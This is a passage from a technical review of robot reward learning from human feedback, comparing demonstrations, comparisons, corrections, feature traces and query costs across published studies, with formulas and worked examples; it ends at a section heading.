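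In simulation, Bıyık and colleagues tested 100 random reward functions on each of four tasks, with one perfect demonstration and 15 comparisons. Alignment was consistently but only slightly higher when the demonstration came first. Leaving the demonstration out lowered alignment much more than changing the order did, especially in the first few queries.

### What one demonstration is worth

Palan and colleagues measured how many comparisons a demonstration could save. They used one hand-tuned set of true weights for each of three tasks and had a planning program produce the demonstrations. One demonstration and ten comparisons taught the learner as much as 30 comparisons alone in Driver, 35 in a simulated moon landing called Lunar Lander, and 20 in a reaching task with a simulated Fetch robot. The saving was therefore between 10 and 25 comparisons. (The paper gives the length of each run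 as 25 comparisons, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or from extending the curves.)

Three demonstrations were better than one in Lunar Lander and, early on, in Driver. In the Fetch task, three were worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for a robot arm. The formula for the starting belief adds up the features of all the demonstrations, so three with the same flaw bias the belief three times as strongly as one.

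They also tried keeping the demonstration as an option in later queries, a method called Iterated Correction. The person ranks the demonstration against two new trajectories, and the winner takes the demonstration's place in the next query, so the person always has at least one reasonable option. When the first query used the worst of 100 simulated demonstrations, ten of these queries were equivalent to about 20 ordinary ones in Lunar Lander and far more than 25 in Driver. When it used the best demonstration, they were equivalent to about 15 in Lunar Lander and 20 in Driver. Some of this gain may come from ranking three trajectories, which can carry 2.6 bits, instead of comparing two.

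Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low. They steered it with a keyboard, and many found this hard. Each person trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. In tests with a simulated user, those two amounts of feedback had worked about equally well. Participants watched the robot act on each learned reward in a rearranged scene.

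Participants significantly preferred the mixed method, both for how well the robot did the task and as a system to use again (p = 0.02 for each). After training on demonstrations alone, the robot often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases the program had put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer to the robot in one of the test scenes. But participants did not rate the mixed method as easier. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each comparison, or 11 minutes over 15 comparisons.

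The study is good evidence for following a demonstration with comparisons rather than more demonstrations. It doesn't show that the initial demonstration helped, because nobody trained the robot with comparisons alone. The evidence that it helps comes only from simulated users.

### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a single model that covers comparisons, demonstrations and many other kinds of feedback. It treats each of them as a noisy choice from a set of options. To use the model, a researcher specifies which options the person had and which trajectory each option stands for. The probability of choosing option c is then

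P(c | θ) = exp(βR(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(βR(ψ(c′)))

where ψ(c) is the trajectory that c stands for and the sum runs over every option c′. Jeon and colleagues show that this is the least committal model of a person who settles for "good enough" and falls short of the best reward by some average amount. The larger the shortfall, the smaller β is.

| Feedback | Options | Trajectory each option stands for | What an error-free answer implies |
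|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself | The chosen one is at least as good as the other |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | The trajectory itself | The demonstration is at least as good as all the others |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The planned trajectory, bent by the push | The result is at least as good as that of any other push |
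| Switching the robot off | Off, or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on | Stopping is at least as good as carrying on |

For a comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary choice formula. For a correction, the bent trajectory is

ψ(Δq) = ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq

where ξ_R is the robot's planned trajectory, Δq is how far the person pushed it, and A determines how the push spreads smoothly to the moments before and after. To learn from several kinds of feedback, the program multiplies their likelihoods, each with its own β.

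The researcher knows which options the person chose from in a comparison but has to guess them for a demonstration, and a wrong guess can change the conclusion. Suppose again that a car can follow three trajectories, with (speed, distance) totals of (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3), and that the person demonstrates (2, 2). The table shows the belief, with β = 1, if the person could have produced any of the three, and the belief if the controls were too clumsy for the fastest one, (3, 0).

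| Candidate θ | Likelihood, three options | Belief | Likelihood, two options | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.260 | 0.254 | 0.881 | 0.485 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.502 | 0.492 | 0.668 | 0.368 |
| (0, 1) | 0.260 | 0.254 | 0.269 | 0.148 |

With three options, the demonstration suggests that the person values speed and distance equally. With two, it is equivalent to choosing A in the background section's comparison, and the evidence favors the speed-only candidate. A program that overestimates what people can do with a keyboard will wrongly treat their limitations as preferences.

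The model also reveals a shortcut in DemPref, whose formula for the starting belief keeps only the numerator. It therefore favors weights that give the demonstration a high score, even if they give every other trajectory a high score too. Suppose the engineer kept the same demonstration but measured distance from a different zero point, which added 5 to every trajectory's total. The full formula would give the same belief as before, but the numerator alone would give a probability of 0.67 to the candidate that puts weight only on distance. DemPref's small β_D weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

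If people can choose how to give feedback, their choice of format is also evidence about what they want. Someone who switches a robot off instead of nudging it probably thinks no small change would fix its plan. Jeon and colleagues model the decision about format as a further choice, with the formats as the options.

### Why demonstrations level off

Jeon and colleagues tested when each format is most useful. Their simulated user moved through 25-by-25 grids in which the reward depended on the red, green and blue values of each cell. The answers contained no errors, so each one ruled out some of the possible weights. Before every query, the program calculated whether a demonstration or a comparison would leave fewer possible weights. It used the average case for demonstrations but the worst case for comparisons, which slightly favoured demonstrations.

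Over ten queries and 50 sets of true weights, demonstrations narrowed the range of possible weights quickly and then levelled off. Comparisons narrowed it more slowly but eventually further. The program that could use both chose demonstrations early and comparisons later. It ended with lower regret on unseen grids than demonstrations alone and needed fewer queries than comparisons alone.

The three car trajectories show why demonstrations stop adding information. Anyone with positive weights whose speed weight is between half and twice their distance weight will demonstrate (2, 2). A hundred perfect demonstrations in that situation would leave the same range of possible weights as one. A comparison between (3, 0) and (0, 3), neither of which this person would demonstrate, shows which weight is larger. Knowing this doesn't change the best trajectory here, but it may in another situation.

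### Choosing the format as the session goes on

DemPref fixes the order in advance. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, in *INQUIRE*, let the program choose the format before each query. It can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison, or a yes-or-no verdict on one trajectory. The program samples possible trajectories from the robot's current position and finds the query with the highest information gain in each format. It then picks the format with the highest

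score = information gain / log(cost)

Fitzgerald and colleagues set the cost at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a verdict. They describe the aim as getting the most information for the cost, but taking the logarithm of the cost shrinks the differences between formats. A demonstration costs four times as much as a verdict, yet the program selects it if it offers 1.9 times the information. If the costs were in minutes, converting them to seconds would lower that threshold to 1.2 times.

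INQUIRE was tested on four simulated tasks, with 20 queries in each. When it ignored query costs, it began three of the tasks with one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, occasionally returning to demonstrations in Lunar Lander. The fourth task was to estimate eight weights directly, and it did not allow demonstrations. There, INQUIRE asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 queries and comparisons after that.

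Accounting for costs led to more verdicts, at the start of a simple control problem, in the middle of direct weight estimation, and throughout Lunar Lander.

On average, INQUIRE learned more accurately than programs limited to one format. It also beat a version of DemPref that used three demonstrations followed by comparisons chosen by volume removal. Its lead was clearest when every query started from the same position, where a second demonstration is nearly a copy of the first. But when query costs were ignored, INQUIRE also mostly selected demonstrations first and comparisons afterward, without having that order built in. Much of its lead over DemPref may therefore come from asking for fewer demonstrations and choosing comparisons by information gain.

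All of this feedback came from a simulated teacher who made no mistakes, and the learner used the same β for all four formats. A real person's mistakes do more damage in some formats than in others. A slightly clumsy demonstration is still roughly right, while a mistaken verdict gives the program the opposite of what the person meant. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest giving each format its own β, which would also change which format the program chooses.

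### Six formats with neural rewards

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of simulated feedback using neural reward functions. Four were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. For the other two, a program grouped similar moments from many trajectories. A "description" is a score for one group, and a "descriptive preference" is a choice of the better of two groups. Of the ten tasks, six involved simulated bodies learning to move, one used a robot arm, and three covered motorway driving, merging and roundabouts.

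With 10,000 pieces of feedback in each format, the two descriptive formats generally trained the best agents. Demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Other formats often matched or beat comparisons. When Metz and colleagues added errors, the rewards learned from descriptions stayed closer to the true reward than those learned from ratings or comparisons.

The descriptions had an advantage because the simulator calculated each group's score from the true rewards. A person would instead have to look at a collection of similar moments and judge their average value, and Metz and colleagues accept that collecting such answers would be difficult. The study also used far more feedback than one person could give, so its results don't show which format leads to the fastest learning from 20 answers.

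Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward function on each of six feedback formats and averaged their predictions. The combined prediction matched the best single format for one simulated runner but did no better than the average format for another. Their preliminary tests suggested that combining only some of the formats would work better than combining all six.

### Learning from everything at once

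When a neural network starts with demonstrations, it usually trains on them and then retrains on comparisons, which can erase what it learned from the demonstrations. LEOPARD, the method in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025), avoids this by training on all the feedback together. It can also learn from failed demonstrations, which show what not to do.

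LEOPARD treats a good demonstration as better than anything the agent has done so far, and a failed one as worse. The person can also rank the demonstrations. For each trajectory ξ, the program fits the probability

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / (exp(βR(ξ)) + Σ exp(βR(ξ′)))

where the sum runs over the trajectories ξ′ that rank below it. The program therefore doesn't have to add up the rewards of every trajectory the person could have demonstrated. As the agent practises, its new trajectories join the ranking.

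Brown and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. Two of them, Half Cheetah and Ant, involve teaching a body to run, and a third, Cliff Walking, involves crossing a grid without falling off the edge. The table gives the average true reward after training. For the staged method, it shows the result from the best of several settings.

| Training | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
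|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged: good demonstrations, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| LEOPARD: good demonstrations and comparisons | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| LEOPARD: comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD: good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD: good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD: all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

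LEOPARD did far better than the staged method in every task, though it also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the staged method could not. The staged method's first stage alone, with the full number of demonstrations and no comparisons, scored higher in all four tasks than both stages together with half as many demonstrations. This fits the idea that the second stage hurt performance.

These results do not count against the order DemPref uses. DemPref multiplies every piece of feedback into one belief, so later comparisons can't erase an earlier demonstration.

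The LEOPARD results weaken the broader case for mixing. Each row used roughly the same total amount of feedback, and the best combination changed from task to task. Good demonstrations alone performed best in two of the four tasks, and adding failed ones helped only in Cliff Walking. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so they were probably better than most people could give.

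### Corrections from real people

People can also correct a robot while it works, without waiting for a question. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a seven-joint robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Their method assumes only that a correction is better than what the robot was about to do, whereas earlier methods often treated a correction as a demonstration of ideal behaviour.

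The program turns each correction into a set of comparisons. It matches 30 points along the corrected path with 30 along the rest of the planned path and treats each corrected point as the better one. It also treats each moment before the person stepped in as better than the next, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse.

The matched points were best for working out where the person wanted the object to go. The mismatch between the program's guesses and the true goal was 0.07, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.16 for the moments before the correction. Comparing the two whole paths gave a mismatch of 0.70, so most of the useful detail was in the individual points. But the moments before the correction were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the matched points.

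A program that used both sources did about as well on each task as one that used only the better source. It also worked about equally well for people whose corrections it had not seen in training. But Wang and Fitzgerald did not have the robot act on what it learned, so it is still unclear whether people would need to correct it less often.

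## The case for settling the features before asking about preferences

Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons all adjust the weights on a list of features that someone drew up beforehand. If the list lacks something that matters, no set of weights can describe what the person wants. If it includes things that don't matter, the program uses up answers ruling them out. And if the person's earlier teaching was careless about one feature, the program starts with a wrong estimate of its weight and has to use its first questions to correct it. Some researchers therefore argue that a robot should settle its features before asking about preferences.

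### What a missing feature does

Suppose a passenger has a weight of 0.6 on speed and 0.8 on smoothness, but the program's feature list includes only speed. The passenger compares drives A and B, where A is one unit faster and one unit less smooth. A's reward minus B's is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so a passenger who makes no errors picks B. The program has data only on speed, so it infers that the passenger dislikes speed. If the faster drives are usually the rougher ones, more answers will strengthen this mistake. The car will then drive slowly even on a smooth, empty road, where the passenger would like to go faster.

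Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, measured this effect with 500 simulated users. Each user had random weights on three features: a robot arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each user gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. Mehta and Losey ran Palan and colleagues' DemPref learner with all three features and again with one removed, averaging over the three possible removals.

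With the full list of features, DemPref ended with the lowest regret of all the methods Mehta and Losey tested. With one feature removed, its regret rose as more answers came in, because the program treated answers about the missing feature as information about the other two. Mehta and Losey's own method, a neural reward function that worked directly from the robot's state without a list of features, ended with more regret than DemPref with the full list but less than DemPref with the incomplete one.

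### What irrelevant features cost

An engineer could guard against missing features by listing everything the robot can measure, but a longer list takes more answers to learn. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, calculated how many more. Suppose the list has d features, only k of them have a weight other than zero, and the person has answered n comparisons. The error here is the average squared error in the predicted reward differences. If the program makes no use of the fact that most weights are zero, the smallest error it can guarantee is proportional to d/n. If it does use that fact, the error can shrink in proportion to

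k log(d/k) / n

even though the program doesn't know which k features matter. With 100 features of which four matter, d is 100 and k log(d/k) is about 13. Ignoring the constants in the two formulas, the second program needs about an eighth as many answers.

The method that reaches this rate has to try all of the nearly four million possible sets of four features. A more practical method penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes the unimportant ones towards zero. With suitable data, its error is proportional to k log(d)/n, where k log(d) is about 18 in this example.

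A neural reward function may still be wrong after a very large number of answers. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) reports an example with a simulated arm that reaches for a target. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the motor commands, but the network also received irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds. After about 52,000 simulated comparisons, the learned reward ranked 96.6% of new pairs correctly. Yet an arm trained on that reward learned to fold up and spin, and it reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward.

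The learned reward was accurate for trajectories like those in the comparisons, but training the arm to maximise it produced trajectories unlike any of them. The arm performed much better when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, and its performance fell almost linearly with the number they left in.

### Learning a feature from comparisons

Katz and colleagues kept four hand-written driving features, close to those in Driver, and used a small neural network to learn a fifth from people's choices. The reward is still a weighted sum, with a fifth term, θ₅Φ₅(ξ), where Φ₅ sums the network's outputs over the trajectory. At each time step the network takes in the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the network and the weights so that the choice formula gives a high probability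 to the person's answers.

Fifteen licensed drivers answered 100 comparisons each. The program trained on 70 of each driver's comparisons and used the other 30 to pick the best five of 40 training runs. Each question showed the best trajectories for two sets of weights that were both probable and far apart. The program did not choose questions by information gain, which could produce a choice between crashing repeatedly into the other car and reversing off the road.

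Each driver then answered another 75 comparisons as a test. Adding the learned feature improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the four written features already predicted best. For that driver, the learned feature led to an unsafe trajectory.

The best trajectories for almost all drivers were nearly identical with only the written features, but varied more with the learned feature. The better predictions suggest that some of this variety reflects real differences in taste, although the drivers did not rate the trajectories.

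The network's inputs also limit what a learned feature can represent. Katz and colleagues' network received the distance to the other car but not whether that car was in front or behind. When they added an input that showed whether the gap between the cars was growing or shrinking, one driver's feature revealed a preference for being ahead.

This method makes the learned reward more accurate but doesn't reduce the number of questions. Each driver answered 100, and the program learned the new feature only after the last one, so it could not use the feature to choose better questions.

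### Teaching a feature directly

The person may already know which feature the robot is missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) lets them teach it with a *feature trace*, in which they move the robot from a state where the feature is high to one where it is low. To teach a robot not to carry coffee over a laptop, for example, the person puts the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

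A trace contains much more information than a comparison, because the feature should be higher at every earlier moment than at every later one. A trace with 39 recorded states, the average in their experiments, gives 741 ordered pairs. The program fits a neural network φ to the pairs with the formula

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

where s and s′ are two states. This is the usual choice formula, applied to one feature at two moments instead of the reward of two trajectories. The program also assumes that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. The finished network joins the list as an ordinary feature, and its weight comes from corrections or other feedback.

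After each corrective push, the robot estimates β together with the weights. If no weighting of its existing features makes the push look sensible, the estimate of β drops below a threshold and the robot asks the person for traces to teach it a new feature. A clumsy push could also lower the estimate, so a robot with a high threshold may ask for lessons it doesn't need, while one with a low threshold may misread a correction that its features can't explain.

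Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm in three tasks, each with one feature missing. They compared it with a neural reward function trained on demonstrations. The trace-based method came closer to the true reward at every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more recorded states.

In a further study, 12 people with technical backgrounds each used a mouse in a simulator to teach three features, with ten traces per feature. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But the researchers had told the participants which features to teach, and an expert's corrections set the weights. Someone who just feels uneasy about how a robot moves may not know what to trace, and Bobu and colleagues mention that comfort may be too abstract to teach this way.

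*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features. Simple features, such as height above the table, needed only about four traces, and more complex ones needed more. Teaching each feature separately and then combining them usually worked better than learning the whole reward from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices did the teaching.

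Mehta and Losey found less benefit from feature traces. In simulations with ten simulated users and three tasks, they gave each method one demonstration and 19 corrections, and gave the trace method feature traces as well. When the robot lacked one feature, the trace method still had higher regret than their neural reward function in all three tasks. When the robot's feature list was complete, the trace method did better in two tasks and about equally well in the third. Each team found that its own method worked best with a feature missing, and the two teams compared traces with different kinds of neural reward. The case for teaching a missing feature first is therefore weaker than the case for having a complete list.

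### When a feature is on the list but poorly taught

An *underspecified feature* is one that matters to the person but that their earlier teaching left unclear. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at a different distance each time. These demonstrations alone don't show whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or had too much else to think about.

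Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the problem by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

Here β₁ measures how consistently the person attended to the first feature. Since β₁ and θ₁ appear only as a product, a careless demonstration of something important can look the same as a careful demonstration of something unimportant.

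The program looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies across the demonstrations. A feature's value tends to stay similar across demonstrations when people attend to it. Some features vary more than others regardless of attention, so the program first simulates demonstrators who attend to different combinations of features to estimate how much each feature varies when someone attends to it and when they ignore it. It then picks the set of neglected features that best fits the real demonstrations.

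Features that don't matter also vary widely, so the program uses a language model to pick out the ones a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and leaves out the rest. This sorts the features into well taught, underspecified and irrelevant groups. The method does nothing about features missing from its list.

In this first paper, the robot names the underspecified feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It treats the original demonstrations as reliable for the well-taught features and the new ones as reliable for the named feature. In simulation, with ten original demonstrations and up to five new ones, this method generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features.

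Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. The robot asked for new demonstrations in one of three ways: without guidance, after showing what it would currently do, or after naming the feature it was unsure about. The table shows the average change in reward on a scale where the best and worst test trajectories differ by 1.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward |
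|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, though the gain was small and depended on the assumption about which demonstrations were reliable for which features. When Merker and colleagues treated all the demonstrations alike, naming the feature gave a change of −0.017, about the same as the other two. When they applied the assumption to all three kinds of request, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature may therefore have helped mainly by giving the program information on how to interpret the new demonstrations.

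The demonstrations changed, but not always in a useful way. When the robot named distance to the laptop, some people moved the arm as far away as possible, while others moved it closer to show a safe working distance. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce their workload either. Five people preferred having the feature named, five preferred to see the robot's current behaviour, and two preferred no guidance.

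### Rebuilding the belief block by block

A person who struggled to control the distance from a laptop the first time may struggle again. *Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same three researchers, therefore replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons. It keeps the sorting method, using it to correct the belief before the first question.

The usual approach is to take the belief from the demonstrations as it stands and choose comparisons by information gain. If the demonstrations were careless about one feature, that belief may be both wrong and fairly certain about its weight, and the first few answers go towards correcting it. The new method summarises the belief as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then changes it to

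b(θ) ∝ exp(−½ (θ − m)ᵀ Λ (θ − m))

The vector m is the new mean. The matrix Λ is the precision, which measures how tightly the belief is concentrated around that mean for each weight. The program sets both separately for each group and removes any links between groups.

| Group | Mean m | Precision Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Kept from the demonstrations | Kept from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | 0, but with no effect | 0, so every value is equally likely |
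| Irrelevant | 0 | High, so the weight stays near 0 |

For an irrelevant feature, the program queries the language model ten times about whether the feature matters. It multiplies the share of "irrelevant" answers by the median precision of the well-taught features, so a higher share concentrates the belief about the feature's weight more tightly near zero.

Suppose the demonstrations give estimated weights of 0.6 for distance from the laptop, 0.05 for distance from a person and 0.2 for distance from an apple, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The program classes the laptop as well taught, the person as underspecified and the apple as irrelevant. The laptop's weight stays at 0.6 ± 0.1. The distribution over the person's weight becomes flat, apart from the usual limit of 1 on the length of θ. If the language model called the apple irrelevant nine times out of ten, the apple's weight becomes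 0 ± 0.11. Almost all the uncertainty is now about the person's weight, so information gain selects pairs that differ in distance from the person without a special rule.

In one simulated scene, a robot carried a coffee cup, and in the other, it carried a sharp utensil near a stove. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors. The simulated user gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, which made 20 combinations across the two scenes. After each answer, the researchers averaged the true rewards of the 20 test trajectories that scored highest under the learned weights.

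Across all 20 combinations, the rebuilt belief beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Two further tests help explain the gain. Correcting only the irrelevant features improved on the standard method, but by less than the full correction, so much of the improvement must come from removing the misleading information about underspecified features. Replacing the original belief with a normal distribution and changing nothing else gave worse results than the standard method. The benefit therefore came from the corrections to the blocks, which more than offset the harm from the simpler distribution.

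Sorting errors reduce the benefit. If the program wrongly classifies a well-taught feature as underspecified, it throws away good information from the demonstrations and has to ask for it again. The program also keeps the same sorting throughout the session, even if the answers suggest that it was wrong.

### Telling the person what to attend to

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it when comparing the two trajectories. A feature query asks the person which feature mattered to them, but here the robot names the feature before they choose. The program then assumes that the named features alone determined the answer:

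P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β Σ θᵢΔΦᵢ))

where the sum runs over the named features only. If A keeps one unit farther from a person but passes two units closer to a laptop, and the robot has named distance from the person, the program ignores the laptop when it interprets the answer.

Each answer therefore provides clear evidence about the named feature, but none about how it compares with the others. In the simulations with one underspecified feature, combining the explanation with the rebuilt belief gave good early results, which declined as more answers came in. With two underspecified features, adding the explanation made little difference. Adding it to the standard method made learning level off at a lower point than with the standard method alone.

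This happens because the simulated user keeps saying that more distance from the person is better and is never asked how much laptop clearance it would give up for that distance, so the estimated weight on the named feature keeps growing. Since θ can have a length of at most 1, the other weights have to shrink. If the named feature's weight reaches 0.95, for example, the other weights together can have a length of at most 0.31. The paper suggests asking people to consider more features as the first one becomes clear, but it leaves open when to do this and whether changing the instructions would confuse them.

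### Twelve people and four versions

The study with people tested the standard and rebuilt beliefs, each with and without an explanation. Twelve people used all four versions in the coffee task. In each version, they answered ten comparisons with distance from the laptop underspecified and ten with distance from the person underspecified. The original demonstrations came from a simulated user and were the same for everyone.

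After ten answers, the rebuilt belief and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount. Using both helped more than the sum of their separate gains (p = 0.002 for the interaction). The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. Workload averaged about 17 out of 100 in the two versions with explanations and about 25 in the two without. The rebuilt belief had no effect on workload.

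Participants did not significantly prefer any of the four versions overall. Some liked knowing what to focus on, but one wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to decide how to balance the features. The explanations also didn't significantly increase people's sense that the questions covered what the robot needed to learn.

These conditions favoured the method. The researchers told participants the task's four objectives, so nobody had to work out what they wanted. They also gave the program the correct sorting, which a robot in use would have to estimate from the demonstrations. The study therefore doesn't show how well people would do if the robot named the wrong feature.

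The explanation helped people even with the standard belief, whereas in simulation that combination did worse than the standard method alone. One possible reason is that the researchers scored the results against their own weights for the four objectives. A participant who valued the objectives differently could answer sincerely and still lower the learned reward's score. When the robot asked participants to focus on distance from the laptop, most people would agree that farther was better. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from replacing a question about personal trade-offs with one that most people would answer the same way.

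The researchers also compared workload in the two explanation conditions with workload in their earlier study, where a different group of 12 gave new demonstrations after an explanation. Answering comparisons was much less physically demanding than giving demonstrations (3.8 versus 31.7 out of 100), but the difference in overall workload (17.4 versus 24.2) was not significant.

Finally, they used the method offline to choose trajectories for a real robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen. After ten queries, the trajectories chosen with the rebuilt belief kept clear of both the stove and a cat. With the standard method, the knife passed closer to the stove or the cat, whichever the demonstrations had neglected. When the neglected feature was whether the knife pointed at the cat, the two methods behaved similarly. The available trajectories varied widely in where the knife pointed, so even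 the standard method had plenty of informative pairs.

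## How accurately people answer each format, and what it costs them

Whichever of the five views they hold, researchers mostly report their gains per query. But people have limited time, get tired, and answer some formats more accurately than others. A richer question speeds up learning only if its extra information makes up for the extra time and any extra mistakes.

### Bits per minute

Suppose a plain comparison takes t seconds, including watching both clips, and yields I bits on average. If a richer query takes s seconds longer, the person could have spent those seconds on more plain comparisons. The richer query therefore wins only if

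extra bits > I · s / t

The table shows how much information three richer formats would have to yield to match plain comparisons worth 0.5 bits each. The times are illustrative: three seconds to choose after the clips end, three more to set a slider instead, seven more to name a feature, and 15 seconds to rank six clips.

| Format | Bits needed, 5-second clips | Bits needed, 30-second clips |
|---|---|---|
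| Slider | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Choice plus feature | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Ranking of six | 1.73 | 1.55 |

Asking the person to name a feature has to add 0.27 bits to justify the extra time when the clips are short, but only 0.06 bits when they are long, because the person has already spent a minute watching. Long waits between questions also lower this threshold. For the participants who complained of waiting 45 seconds for each comparison, answering a second question about the same pair would have added little to the total time. Long clips do much less to justify asking for a ranking, because the person has to watch more of them.

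Accuracy can matter as much as time. If a tiring format raised the error rate from 10% to 15%, each choice would lose 0.14 of its possible 0.53 bits. If thinking about reasons lowered the rate from 10% to 5%, each choice would gain 0.18 bits, most of what is needed to offset the time the feature question takes with short clips.

### Which formats people find hard

People's ratings of easy pairs, sliders and feature queries come from different groups doing different tasks, so they can't be compared directly. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons) compared four formats on the same tasks: giving a demonstration, giving a thumbs up or down, comparing two options, and marking the best part of one option.

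Half of the 144 participants taught a program to land a simulated spacecraft, and the other half taught one to caption photographs. Each person answered five questions in every format. While they worked, participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slow reactions suggested that the main task was taking up their attention.

In the landing task, comparisons took significantly longer than demonstrations or thumbs, and people were less confident in their answers. Demonstrations kept people busier than thumbs, judging by their reactions to the circle, but people still ranked demonstrations first and comparisons second. In the caption task, they ranked thumbs first and writing their own caption third. In both tasks, they ranked marking the best part last and found it the most frustrating and demanding, and it took the longest.

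These results contradict the common assumption that comparisons are easy and demonstrations are hard, at least for a spacecraft that people can fly with four keys. The order would probably change if people had to steer a seven-joint arm. Marking is the closest of the four formats to explaining a choice, so its poor ratings suggest that people may also rate richer formats poorly, although picking a feature from a short list is simpler than selecting part of a video.

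Koppol and colleagues measured confidence rather than correctness, so their results can't be converted into bits per minute. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) surveyed the wider field in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* and found no study that directly linked such differences in workload to how well the machine learned. They also found no common measure of the burden teaching places on a person. Time leaves out mental effort, and people's own ratings of effort vary widely.

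### Questions that show what the robot has learned

People also lose time by answering questions after the robot has learned enough. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) argues that people judge what a robot knows from the questions it asks. If a robot has learned where to stack some dishes but not how high to carry them, and it chooses questions by information gain, it might ask a person to compare a low trajectory that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. The answer would be useful to the robot, but the person would think it still didn't know where the dishes go.

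Habibian and colleagues summarise the robot's knowledge as z, which contains the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the trajectories it currently considers best. They assume that people expect the clips in a question Q to have a similar mean μ_Q and standard deviation σ_Q:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

If the robot's stacking distance is 0 ± 0 and its carrying height is 0.5 ± 0.3, two clips that both stack the dishes, one carrying them at a height of 0.2 and the other at 0.8, match z exactly, so the exponential is 1. If one clip instead leaves the dishes a distance of 1 from the stack, the exponential falls to 0.61.

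The robot chooses the question that maximises

information gain + λ · b_H(z)

where b_H(z) is the probability the person would give to the robot's actual state of knowledge after seeing its recent questions, and λ sets the balance. As the robot learns, there is less information left to gain, so the questions gradually shift towards showing what it knows.

In simulations with a robot arm and a car, the robot learned as quickly with this method as with information gain alone. The simulated person found out no more about the robot's learning from questions chosen by information gain alone than from random questions. Choosing questions only to reveal the robot's knowledge made learning about as slow as choosing them at random.

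Ten people then taught a real robot three tasks with each method. They found the combined method's questions easier and more revealing, but rated the learned behaviour about the same. In a second study, ten other people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, up to 12 questions. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions, but participants answered all 12 with information gain alone and about six with the combined method.

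The two methods learned at about the same rate, so counting bits per query would not have shown this saving. The combined method also helped people notice failures. When the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, participants identified the problem with the combined method, but with information gain alone they were unsure whether the robot had learned anything.

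### Assuming the wrong β

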